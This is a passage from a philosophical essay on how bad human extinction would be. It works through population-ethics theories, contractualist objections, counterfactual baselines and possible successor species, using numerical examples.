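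For example, let the multiplier be 10*N*/(*N* + 10), where *N* is the population in billions. It is 5 for ten billion people, about 9.2 for 110 billion, and never reaches 10. Counting only present and future people, extinction scores 50 × 5 = 250, and survival scores about 292. So survival is better, although it lowers the average. Even if the future contained a million times as many people at welfare 30, the score would not exceed 300. A multiplier that levelled off early enough would make survival worse than extinction, as on the average view.

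The table shows how much survival adds when the future holds 100 billion people at welfare 30, and when it holds 10<sup>17</sup> people, as in the billion-year future described earlier. The rows use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Theory | 100 billion future people | 10<sup>17</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | +3,000 billion | +3 billion billion |
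| Critical level of 20 | +1,000 billion | +1 billion billion |
| Critical level of 40 | −1,000 billion | −1 billion billion |
| Average view, ignoring the past | −18 | −20 |
| Average view, with 110 billion past people at 10 | +8 | +17 |
| Variable-value view, ignoring the past | +42 | +50 |

On the total and critical-level views, a million times as many future people make extinction a million times as bad, because these theories are additive, meaning that each life contributes a fixed amount no matter who else exists. On the average and variable-value views, the same increase changes how bad extinction is only slightly if we ignore the past. If we count the 110 billion past people, it only about doubles the badness on the average view. Someone who holds one of these two views can think extinction would be bad without thinking it matters vastly more than the welfare of people alive today.

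Tarsney and Thomas argue that this contrast is misleading in practice because the world already contains so many other individuals. Suppose *Z* individuals exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of *c*. If we add *n* people at welfare *w*, the average rises by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*). When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes as we add people, so doubling *n* roughly doubles the gain. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view whose threshold is *c*. They prove that variable-value views do the same once the background population is large enough.

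On the average view, the value of adding future people depends on the size of the background population. Only about 100 billion humans have ever lived, but if other mammals count too, Tarsney and Thomas's cautious estimate is 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> individuals since the dinosaurs died out. They compare adding 10<sup>17</sup> future people at welfare 2 with raising the welfare of ten billion people alive today from 1 to 1.5. Without any background population, adding the future people is only about twice as valuable. With 10<sup>13</sup> background individuals at welfare 0, it is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10<sup>20</sup> it is about 40 million times as valuable. The 10<sup>13</sup> figure is a low estimate for past mammals that counts them for less because they have smaller brains and shorter lives, while 10<sup>20</sup> assumes a thousand alien civilisations as large as ours might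 become.

So a believer in the average view may have to care about the size of the future. This is uncomfortable, because the result relies on the same feature that the Egyptology objection attacks, except that the background lives are those of mice and perhaps aliens instead of Egyptians. It also weakens one of the main reasons for holding the view, which is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If enough background individuals have welfare at or below zero, adding a huge number of lives barely worth living is better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones, which is very close to that conclusion. If the average wild animal has a life worse than nothing, even adding people whose lives are not worth living could improve the world, as long as they suffer less than the animals did.

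Tarsney and Thomas compare outcomes rather than gambles, so their result doesn't settle how much someone who accepts the average view should give up to reduce a risk of extinction. But it suggests that rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid caring about large numbers.

### Inequality and suffering

On some theories, the distribution of welfare matters. Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. They add up lives, as the total view does, but first adjust each person's welfare so that every further unit counts for less. As a result, a life at −30 is worse than a life at 30 is good. If half of all future people were at each level, the future would be neutral on the total view but bad on the prioritarian view. In our example everyone is well above zero, so prioritarians would still rank survival above extinction, and a larger future above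 a smaller one.

Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, and this can count in favour of extinction. In the example, extinction leaves everyone who lives from now on at exactly 50. Survival creates a gap of 20 between each of the ten billion people alive now and each of the 100 billion who come later. If we add up these gaps, more people nearly always means more inequality. But there are other ways to measure it. Arrhenius compares a world with one person at 10 and one at 20 to a world with one person at 10 and 999 at 20. The second has 999 unequal pairs instead of one, but it also has 498,501 equal pairs, and an egalitarian could count those as good. Egalitarians also usually care about welfare as well as equality, so they can prefer survival even if it increases inequality.

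Negative utilitarianism is far less favorable to survival. On this view, an outcome is worse if it contains more suffering, and no amount of happiness can make up for it. Suppose each future person's welfare of 30 consists of 40 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Survival then adds 1,000 billion units of suffering, which the 4,000 billion units of happiness can't offset.

In 1958 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly, because everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living. Few philosophers today take negative utilitarianism seriously, and this objection is the most famous reason. But Mogensen points out that Smart's argument isn't valid as it stands, because it ignores other animals. If wild animals became more numerous after we were gone, and this added more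 suffering than our extinction prevented, a negative utilitarian should want humanity to survive. The view seems to favour the end of all beings that can suffer, which doesn't make it more attractive. Simon Knutsson, who has defended the idea that an empty world could be better, thinks it is fine to argue that people should stop having children, but rejects violence.

One can give suffering special weight without ignoring happiness. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that some fairly ordinary judgments lead to the conclusion that no amount of happiness can compensate for some depth of suffering. In outline, the argument goes like this:

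1. Some populations of people in terrible agony are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy people we add to the world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living alongside them makes the overall change bad.
3. If we replace those mildly bad lives with the agony from step 1, the change is even worse.
4. So adding the agony makes the world worse, however many happy people we add with it.

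The total view rejects step 1. A million lives at −100 total −100 million, so 101 million lives at −1 are worse. Many people find this about as hard to believe as the repugnant conclusion, which it mirrors. The two-score version of the total view rejects step 2, because some lives could contain so much of the higher goods that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. Mogensen applies this to chickens raised for meat, of which the United States produced nearly nine billion in 2007. If their lives are only slightly bad, the best human lives could outweigh any number of them. That condition is doubtful, because observers disagree sharply about how much these birds suffer.

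Anyone who accepts all four steps has reason to worry about a very large future. It would be surprising if none of 10<sup>17</sup> people lived in agony, and if enough of them did, everyone else's happiness could not make up for it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, replies that giving suffering this much weight need not make extinction desirable all things considered. Wild animals would go on suffering without us, and our descendants might be the only ones able to help them.

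## Could extinction be bad or wrong for reasons other than lost future lives?

Many people want humanity to continue because they care about things people have made or begun, or about humanity itself, rather than about how much happiness the future could contain. These concerns might explain why extinction is so bad, even if we leave open whether new lives make the world better.

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and uses this distinction to sort views about extinction into three groups. On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is bad too. On a pro-extinction view, that absence is better than our continuing to exist. Few people with pro-extinction views want anyone killed. Benatar, for instance, would accept a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having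 children, but not a "killing-extinction".

Torres compares the groups by imagining extinctions caused by a superintelligent AI. If the AI killed everyone violently, all three groups would condemn it. Now suppose that it persuades everyone, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would have no objection, as long as the last generations don't suffer, and Benatar would presumably welcome this outcome. But the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If the AI instead kills everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning, people with equivalence views disagree, because some of them follow Epicurus in thinking that death can't harm the person who dies.

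Sidgwick was counting lost happiness, but extinction could involve other losses too. The last survivor in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* mourns painting, music, philosophy and laughter. If the size of such a loss doesn't depend on how many people would have lived, the loss could still be very large, but it can't make the stakes look astronomical as the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives does.

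### Projects that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. Although nothing bad would happen to us, Scheffler thinks most of us would be horrified, and that much of what we do would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher whose work might lead to a treatment in forty years, for example, would have little reason to carry on. Scheffler concludes that we depend on other people living after us more than we usually notice.

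If people know the end is coming, their despair is part of going extinct, so it counts on an equivalence view. Benatar suggests that concern for the last generations could justify having some children, to make the decline more gradual. If nobody sees the end coming, there is no despair, but the researcher's work still comes to nothing. To count that as a loss, we have to think either that it is bad in itself or that events after her death can make her life go worse.

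Either way, the loss doesn't grow much with the length of the future. The researcher needs successors for a few decades, and a novelist might hope for readers for a few centuries. Neither project would become ten million times more worthwhile if humanity lasted ten million centuries. Later generations would have projects too, but counting those means again counting the lives of people who may never exist.

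Debts to the past have a similar limit. The philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that many people made grave sacrifices for future generations, and that we would wrong them by letting humanity end, because only good future lives can make those sacrifices worthwhile. But the number of people who made such sacrifices is the same however long the future is. We may also have repaid some of the debt already. If a soldier died in 1944 so that his grandchildren could live in freedom, they may already have done so. Someone who made a sacrifice for humanity's distant future has a stronger complaint, but there can't have been many such people.

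### Keeping what already exists

Scheffler also thinks that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a related conservatism, on which we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, a museum would have some reason not to burn a good painting even if burning it were a way to get a better one. Humanity exists and is valuable, so we seem to have the same kind of reason to keep it.

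This supports our survival less firmly than it appears to, because forests, reefs and other species are valuable too, and many of them would do better without us. A conservative who counts all of them has to weigh the value of our survival against the value of what we destroy, and it isn't obvious which is greater.

It is also unclear what we should conserve. Everyone alive today will die whether or not humanity continues, so it must be something that outlasts individuals, such as the species or its way of life. But then a conservative has reason to resist replacing humans with very different successors, even better ones. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least our moral status, including non-biological ones. Their largest figure, 10<sup>45</sup> future lives, is for digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is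 can't use that figure, and might want to prevent such a future.

### Humanity as valuable in itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers probably the most developed alternative to counting future lives. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a language might be. On his view, we should want something with final value to survive and flourish, which doesn't require making as much of it as possible. If pandas are valuable in this way, we should be very sorry to lose the last of them, but we needn't want ten times as many. Frick can therefore accept that adding happy people is neutral and still say there is a moral reason to prevent extinction.

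This value doesn't depend on numbers, so its weight matters, but Frick deliberately takes no stand on how much it weighs. The asteroid system discussed earlier, which would cost $20 billion and reduce the chance of extinction by one in two million, gives some idea of what is at stake. Suppose humanity's own value equals that of all eight billion present lives, so that extinction is as bad as sixteen billion deaths. The system then saves the equivalent of 8,000 lives, at $2.5 million each instead of $400. To do as well as bed nets at $4,000 a life, humanity's own value would have to be about 1,250 times that of everyone now alive.

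Even without counting people, the stakes would again be astronomical if each further century of human existence added the same amount of value. A billion-year future would then contain ten million times as much value as a single century, even if the population stayed small. But this assumption doesn't fit well with the kind of value Frick describes. He distinguishes cherishing something that can last, such as a person or a species, from savouring something brief, such as a concert. Someone who cherishes a cathedral wants it to go on standing, but doesn't have to think that 2,000 years of it would be twice as good as 1,000.

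In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) is sceptical of all these additional values. Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all accept that survival is worth having only if people's lives go reasonably well. So at some point bad lives must outweigh the additional value, and Fanciullo asks where that point is.

To illustrate Fanciullo's argument with numbers, suppose 100 billion people will live after us, each with welfare of either 1 or −1. If all the lives are at 1, survival is better than extinction, and if all are at −1, it is presumably worse. Now imagine changing the lives from 1 to −1 one at a time. On the total view, survival stops being better when 50 billion lives are bad. If humanity's existence is worth an extra 10 billion units, the threshold rises to 55 billion, and if it is worth an extra 40 billion, to 70 billion. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between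 such thresholds.

A defender could say that the additional value counts only when total welfare isn't negative. Survival would then be better than extinction if exactly half the lives were bad, but worse if one more life were bad. Fanciullo replies that the additional value would then be no greater than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one, so there is little point in believing in it.

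Another option is to say that survival and extinction are "imprecisely equal" in the middle cases. Einstein and Bach might be imprecisely equal in genius, for example, and one more paper by Einstein wouldn't settle which was greater. But if survival is clearly worse than extinction when all the lives are bad, at some point it must stop being imprecisely equal and become worse. Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would also be arbitrary.

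His reply to the first defence seems mistaken. The point at which survival stops being better doesn't determine how much the additional value adds when the future is good. Someone could think humanity is worth 1,000 billion units whenever people on the whole live well, and nothing otherwise. Survival would still stop being better at the halfway point, but in every good future extinction would be much worse than the total view implies. It is strange that one bad life could remove so much value, but a value that grew gradually as lives improved would avoid this.

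The charge of arbitrariness is also weaker than it sounds. Most of us can't say how many good concerts would make up for losing a friend, but we don't conclude that music or friendship has no value. Fanciullo concedes that there may be a correct answer we can't see, and says only that we should be suspicious. His argument is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use humanity's final value in a calculation. If nobody can say even roughly whether it is worth eight billion lives or ten trillion, we can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing asteroid impacts.

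### Who would be wronged?

Some philosophers start by asking whether anyone would have grounds to complain about extinction, rather than how bad it would be. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualist theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them, not because it would lower total happiness.

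The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has applied this theory to extinction. She argues that people who never exist can't object, so the loss of their lives doesn't make extinction wrong. The loss of civilisation or intelligent life could make it wrong only through its effects on particular people. The other possible reasons are the early and painful deaths of people who do exist, and their grief and despair. She concludes that if a principle allowing extinction had no involuntary bad effects on anyone alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people, but it might not wrong anyone if it honestly persuaded them all not to have children.

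A contractualist can still think that extinction would be a tragedy. Scanlon's theory covers what we owe to each other, and he allows that we can have other kinds of reasons, such as a reason to protect a canyon even if nobody's welfare depends on it. A contractualist could therefore agree with Frick that humanity is worth preserving, but deny that we owe its preservation to people who might never be born.

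Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, concedes more to longtermists than Finneron-Burns does by assuming that a fixed number of future people will exist whatever we do, and that they can complain just as present people can. She still argues that their complaints are usually too weak to create a duty. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, which a cheap pill would remove. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can afford only one option. Giving everyone the pill saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualists compare complaints one at a time rather than adding them up, and Arthur's complaint about near-certain death is much stronger than anyone else's about a 0.005% risk.

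One could reply that if the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, so we should count their deaths even though we don't know who they are. Curran accepts that this reasoning might favour the pill. But a global catastrophe kills everybody or nobody. If the 100 million people share a single 0.005% risk, there is a tiny chance that they all die, but no likely outcome in which 5,000 of them do. We therefore have to discount each person's complaint by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint is again the strongest.

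But this also seems to rule out ordinary disaster planning. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and protecting the city would mean leaving one sick man to die. Most of us think a government should protect the city, but this case has the same structure as the disease case. Curran suggests judging a whole programme of such projects together. Any one project will probably save nobody, but if there are enough of them, we can be nearly sure that at least one will save lives.

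She doubts that this would help with catastrophes in the far future, since we would need far too many projects. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If each project had exactly that chance, independently of the others, we would need about 460,000 of them, costing $460 trillion, for a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. If the chance were one in 1,000, which their lower bound allows, about 4,600 projects would be enough. But no number of projects could give a 99% chance of preventing a catastrophe that was unlikely to happen anyway.

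Curran also admits that her solution has problems. A programme with a 70% chance of saving a city looks well worth having, but 70% isn't near certainty. A useless project could also count as justified merely because it belonged to a programme that worked. She suggests that contractualists could do better by letting complaints of similar seriousness add up. This would help with the 70% programme, but she thinks the complaints of people in the far future would still usually be too weak.

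### Can the stakes be high enough to create a duty?

Greaves and MacAskill try to get from what is best to what we must do without assuming that we must always do what is best. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises:

1. If the difference in value between our options is very large, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
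2. The most important decisions we face today are like this.

It follows that we ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions, and Greaves and MacAskill think such options are the ones that do most for the far future. Emergencies support the first premise. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries or even live apart from their families, which they would normally be free to refuse. The second premise is most plausible when someone has already decided how much to give to charity and only has to choose where. Greaves and MacAskill don't think the argument would justify atrocities. They say that even if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run, that wouldn't justify the guillotine.

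The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise in another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues. She thinks we have no general duty to do as much good as possible, whereas the premise suggests that we do and that our own interests can sometimes outweigh it. In her view, we should help others often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, even when a better option would require little sacrifice. Saving resources for future generations is then one of many ways to do our share.

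The forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* responds with a case in which a stranger is drowning and you can send a robot lifeguard by pressing a button. Refusing to press it because you are personally committed to promoting music would be indecent. Some people might think you could choose a second button that supports the arts instead, but if the first button would prevent a genocide, you clearly have to press it. The post also argues that even if doing more good isn't strictly a duty, a good person deciding where to give would want to know which option was better and wouldn't stop at the minimum.

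That seems right about the buttons, and it makes Unruh's latitude hard to accept when helping requires no sacrifice. But the drowning stranger and the victims of genocide already exist, so someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can press every button in these examples and still deny that we have to create happy people. The post replies that we can avoid creating a miserable child for that child's sake, so we should be able to create a happy one for the same kind of reason. This assumes that the two cases are alike, which defenders of the asymmetry deny.

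In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen also objects to inferring that we must do something because it is best. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper illustrates his challenge with Hiroko, who can have either a mildly happy child or no child. Few people would say she has to have the child. If the child would be extremely happy, having it might be a much better outcome, but the child still wouldn't be worse off for never existing. Mogensen's challenge is that raising welfare in this impersonal way may be best without being obligatory.

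Greaves and MacAskill think objections of this sort would also rule out duties we do have. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If we had no duties where identities change, we would have hardly any duty to prevent that damage. They give a similar answer to people who refuse to add up small benefits. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that this example may not settle the question, because the Briton wasn't giving up a chance to save many identified people. Curran considers a choice that does involve giving up such a chance, and argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with plausible forms of scepticism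 about adding up benefits.

The climate example is also less helpful for extinction than for other catastrophes. We can owe it to whoever lives in 2300 not to leave them a ruined planet, without owing it to anyone to ensure that people exist in 2300. A duty to whoever lives in the future would count against a permanent dictatorship, since its subjects would exist and could complain, but not against everyone choosing to have no children.

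Someone could also accept the first premise but deny that it favours the far future. Suppose extinction is worse than eight billion deaths only because humanity's own value is also lost, and that this value equals the combined value of all present lives. Then a donor who had to fund the better option, the asteroid system or bed nets, would buy the nets.

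## Compared with what is an existential catastrophe bad?

How much humanity loses by going extinct depends on what would have happened otherwise. So far the assumed alternative has mostly been a long future, but there is an argument that the future would usually be very short.

### The same disaster, slightly later

Imagine that an engineered virus has killed everyone by 1 March 2050. For people to be alive on 2 March, the virus would only have had to spread a little more slowly, killing everyone by the end of the month instead. Compared with that, humanity loses only a few unpleasant weeks by going extinct on 1 March. We can say the same about any other date and cause, so it seems that extinction at a particular time is never a great loss.

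Mogensen points out a similar puzzle about the death of one person, and borrows a solution from Jeff McMahan. Suppose a young woman steps off the kerb without looking, and a bus kills her. If we change only as much as we must to stop her dying then, the bus still hits her and she dies of her injuries a few weeks later. By that comparison she lost only a few weeks of life, but nobody would conclude that her death was a minor misfortune. McMahan instead imagines the cause of death completely absent, while keeping as much as possible of her life up to then. She then crosses the road safely and probably lives for decades. In the same way, we should compare the extinction of 2050 with a history in which nobody released the virus.

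This remedy also rules out comparing extinction with a near miss. If the virus had left a few million people who could never rebuild, that would have been an existential catastrophe too, and extinction would look only slightly worse by comparison. Mogensen notes that removing the cause also removes most outcomes of this kind.

We still have to decide how much of the cause to remove. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) considers a case in which a soldier named Ivan shoots a cavalry officer dead during a charge. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer seconds later. McMahan says we should remove the whole chain of causes behind the fatal shot, including the battle and the war. That also removes Boris's bullet, so the officer has lost many years. But in another case, a bus kills Joe, who is 29 and has an undiagnosed disease that would have killed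 him within two months. Removing the accident leaves the disease, so Joe lost at most two months.

The earlier example of a war in 2050 and a pandemic in 2060 could fit either case. If the pandemic would have come from a weapons programme that the same conflict produced, we remove both from the baseline, and the loss from the war is humanity's whole future. If the pandemic has nothing to do with the war, we keep it in the baseline, and the loss is only ten years.

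That is hard to accept about a war that kills everyone. McMahan answers that Joe did lose a long life, but he lost it to the accident and the disease together. Humanity would likewise lose its long future to the war and the pandemic together. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), a review of McMahan's later book, finds this unconvincing when someone murders a man whom hired killers would have shot later that day. It proposes that death harms us by taking away the basic powers of a living person, which are valuable however long we would have kept them. A similar account could be given of extinction, especially by someone who agrees with Frick that humanity is valuable for its own sake. But it wouldn't explain why losing a billion years is worse than losing ten.

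We could also keep removing threats from the comparison until none are left. For a person, we might stop once the imagined life reaches a normal length, though McMahan thinks this gives the wrong answer in some cases. Humanity has no normal lifespan, so the only obvious stopping point is a physical limit, such as the end of the Earth's habitability. Anyone who says that preventing one war would give humanity another billion years is therefore assuming that nothing else would end humanity first.

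Sometimes we can't imagine away the cause of a death without also changing much of what came before it. If someone dies of an illness that had weakened her for many years, removing the illness would change those years too. Mogensen suggests that extinction from climate change might be like this. A world that never warmed, or one where warming stopped at the 1°C we reached in 2017, differs too much from ours to be the only comparison, because existing and planned fossil-fuel infrastructure already commits us to more than 1.5°C. The right comparison lies somewhere between those worlds and fatal warming, but it is hard to say where. The exact point matters little if civilisation would flourish for millions of years anywhere in that range, but it matters a great deal if part of the range involves permanent collapse.

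### Judging an event and choosing an act

McMahan wants a general judgement of how bad a death is, to establish how much we should pity the person who died. He accepts that we need a different comparison when making decisions. In one of his examples, a man of thirty is dying of cancer, and doctors can prevent a haemorrhage that would otherwise kill him today. Dying today is a tragedy compared with never having had cancer. But if the doctors can give him only a few more days of agony, dying today may be a mercy compared with living through them, and the doctors should use this second comparison.

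Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, doubts that there is much left to find out after we have made such comparisons. Dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84. If we then ask whether dying at 82 is bad, Broome thinks we are only asking which comparison someone has in mind. By the same reasoning, if the years in between are good, extinction in 2050 is better than extinction in 2040 and worse than extinction in 2060, and there is no further fact about how bad it is. These comparisons are all we need for making decisions, though they may disappoint someone who wants to know how much to regret extinction.

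When we choose between acts, we compare everything that could follow from each option. Suppose the war and the unrelated pandemic are both certain to happen unless someone prevents them. Preventing only the war gains ten years, while preventing only the pandemic gains nothing, because the war comes first. Preventing both gains the whole future. We therefore can't value each project separately and add up the results, since the value of stopping the war depends on what other people do about the pandemic.

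If the pandemic has only a 90% chance of happening, preventing the war gains ten years plus a 10% chance of a billion more, which is 100 million years in expectation. So the losses in the original puzzle are tiny only if the next disaster is almost inevitable. Other threats would reduce the 100 million years, perhaps by a great deal. People alive today could gain far less, because they age.

### Potential and expectation

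People commonly measure the loss from a catastrophe against either how good the future could have been or how good we should have expected it to be. Bostrom's definition takes the first approach by referring to the destruction of humanity's potential, as does the philosopher Toby Ord's, which Greaves quotes.

The loss of potential and the loss of expected value can differ greatly. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 10. Then a world government takes permanent control and fixes the value of the future at 8. Humanity's potential falls by 92%, from 100 to 8, but the expected value of the future falls by only 20%, from 10 to 8. Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe has to destroy a large fraction of expected value, perhaps 90% or 50%, and 20% is well below either threshold. If the government had fixed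 the value at 12 instead, it would have destroyed 88% of humanity's potential while raising expected value by 20%.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, argue that the baseline should be the future's expected value. They imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If we say its rise isn't an existential catastrophe, we leave out the kind of event we most want to avoid. But if we say it is one, and humanity then escapes, the destruction of potential wasn't permanent. Expected value avoids this difficulty because it can fall when the regime takes over and rise again if people escape.

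Greaves considers a similar regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, the regime hasn't reduced it, since that future can still happen. But if the regime's own future is worth nothing, and overthrowing it would restore our expected value of 10, then its rise reduces the expected value from 10 to 0.1. One could instead define potential as the value we would expect if humanity always chose the best course of action. This definition doesn't help with dictatorships, which are dangerous because we don't expect people to choose well. Greaves concludes that potential, sensibly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

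Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that if the last hope of escape later disappears, this is a second existential catastrophe, because humanity loses most of its remaining expected value. In the example, the first catastrophe reduces expected value by 9.9 and the second by 0.1. The second takes everything that was left, but the loss is 99 times smaller. A person choosing which catastrophe to prevent should care about the amount lost rather than the proportion.

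They also point out that if we measure against the best we could do, failing to gain something counts as a catastrophe. By that standard, a planet where life could have arisen but never did has been in a catastrophe for billions of years, even though nothing happened there. They prefer to say that the planet missed an "existential eucatastrophe", their name for an event that greatly increases expected value.

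Measuring against expectation has a complication of its own, because bad news can lower our expectations without making anything worse. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for a revolution. If they find out, their estimate of the future's value will fall sharply, although the catastrophe happened when the regime took over. We therefore have to ask what the discovery causes, not only what it is evidence for, and it doesn't cause the regime to be permanent.

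A large loss of expected value doesn't have to be permanent either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all, after which history continues as normal. If there are enough victims, this could be as bad as extinction. Bostrom's definition excludes it because he requires permanent damage. Greaves thinks there may be a practical reason to exclude it too, since none of the catastrophes people worry about looks like this. But a decision-maker who could stop the sadist should count the harm in full, whether or not we call it an existential catastrophe.

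### What would take our place?

If humans went extinct, something else of value might take our place. Suppose a human future would be worth 100, and that after our extinction there would be a 50% chance of a replacement worth 60. The future without us then has an expected value of 30, so the expected loss from extinction is 70 rather than 100.

MacAskill (2026) takes this possibility seriously in *Supplement*, a technical companion to his essays on improving the long-run future. He thinks that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually, since the planet has hundreds of millions of habitable years left. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If we put both chances at 50% and value either replacement at 60, the chance of getting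 one of them is 75%, and the expected loss from human extinction is only 55.

Greaves says that an alien civilisation elsewhere shouldn't stop us from counting the end of life from Earth as a catastrophe. This is compatible with MacAskill's point. Aliens who would settle our part of the universe only if we were gone reduce the loss, but those who would exist in the same numbers whatever happens to us don't, because they are part of both outcomes.

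The cause of extinction can therefore matter a lot. A pathogen engineered to kill humans would probably spare distantly related animals, because diseases spread less easily between species that are genetically distant. An asteroid that killed all large land animals would leave evolution much further from producing another intelligent species. An AI that killed us might spread through space and leave no room for anyone else. The table uses invented figures to show how much the cause could matter. It ignores aliens except where the AI would keep them out.

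| Cause of extinction | What might follow | Expected value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that kills only humans | 50% chance of a successor worth 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Asteroid that kills all large land animals | 20% chance of a successor worth 60 | 12 | 88 |
| AI that spreads and creates nothing of value | No room for other successors | 0 | 100 |
| AI that spreads and creates flourishing minds | A certain successor worth 60 | 60 | 40 |

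The last two rows differ only in what the AI creates. Greaves argues that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the new beings share the properties that make humans matter, chiefly intelligence and the capacity for welfare. Even an AI that felt nothing could in principle create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. Ord's definition also leaves some room for this view. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he does not mean his focus on humanity to exclude the value of other animals.

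There are reasons not to assume that a successor species would use the future as well as our descendants would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of human brains. Our descendants are more likely to share those values than another species is, so by our lights they would probably make better use of the future. Mogensen is also wary of leaving the future to the values of a species that replaced us, perhaps at our expense, though he thinks our own values are "no doubt badly mistaken in various ways". If the successor's values were better than ours, someone who cares only about how good the future is should welcome the replacement.

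We may also be unable to tell whether an AI successor has any welfare at all. If we think there is a 50% chance that the AI in the last row feels nothing, and that its future would then be worthless, the expected value falls from 60 to 30. Someone who wants to conserve humanity itself would count the replacement as a loss even if the successor were as happy as we would have been. A successor that evolved on Earth would also arrive late. If it took 300 million years to evolve, nearly a third of the planet's remaining billion habitable years would be gone.

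Replacement affects pessimists differently from optimists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe Ana, who expects the human future to contain more bad than good. If she thinks the alternatives would be worse, she has some reason to want humanity to survive. For example, if the human future is worth −20 and there is a 50% chance of a replacement worth −60, extinction has an expected value of −30, so survival is better. But the replacement has to be bad enough to make up for the chance that nobody replaces us. If it were worth −30 instead, extinction would have an expected value of −15, and Ana should still prefer extinction.

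### Surviving and flourishing

The same supplement offers a simple model of what we can do for the long-run future. It sets the value of the future at zero if all life from Earth dies out, and at 1 for a "best feasible future", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well we think things could go. We can then write the expected value of the future as

the chance of surviving this century × the expected value of the future if we do.

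Strictly, we should split the second factor again, because humanity might survive this century and die out in the next. MacAskill assumes that we can't affect this later risk. The chance of surviving it then multiplies the value of every option by the same number, so we can leave it out when comparing them. He calls the two remaining factors Surviving, or *S*, and Flourishing, or *F*.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that *S* is above 80% and *F* is below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

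The general formula for this ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)], so it depends heavily on the estimates. If *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%, the ratio is only 1.9. With 95% and 5% it is 361, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. MacAskill's figure for *F* is low because he thinks that very good futures are a narrow target and that our descendants probably won't home in on it. He defends both claims in essays with Fin Moorhouse.

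These ratios compare the sizes of two problems, but they don't measure how much good a given amount of work would do. MacAskill thinks improving *F* is probably 10 to 100 times harder, but he also thinks it is 10 to 100 times more neglected. He treats these as roughly cancelling and concludes that both kinds of work deserve similar priority. The gain of 0.72 is measured against humanity's potential, and nobody has a plan for achieving it. If the best feasible future contains an enormous number of lives, the gain of 0.02 is also enormous, because it is 2% of that future's value.

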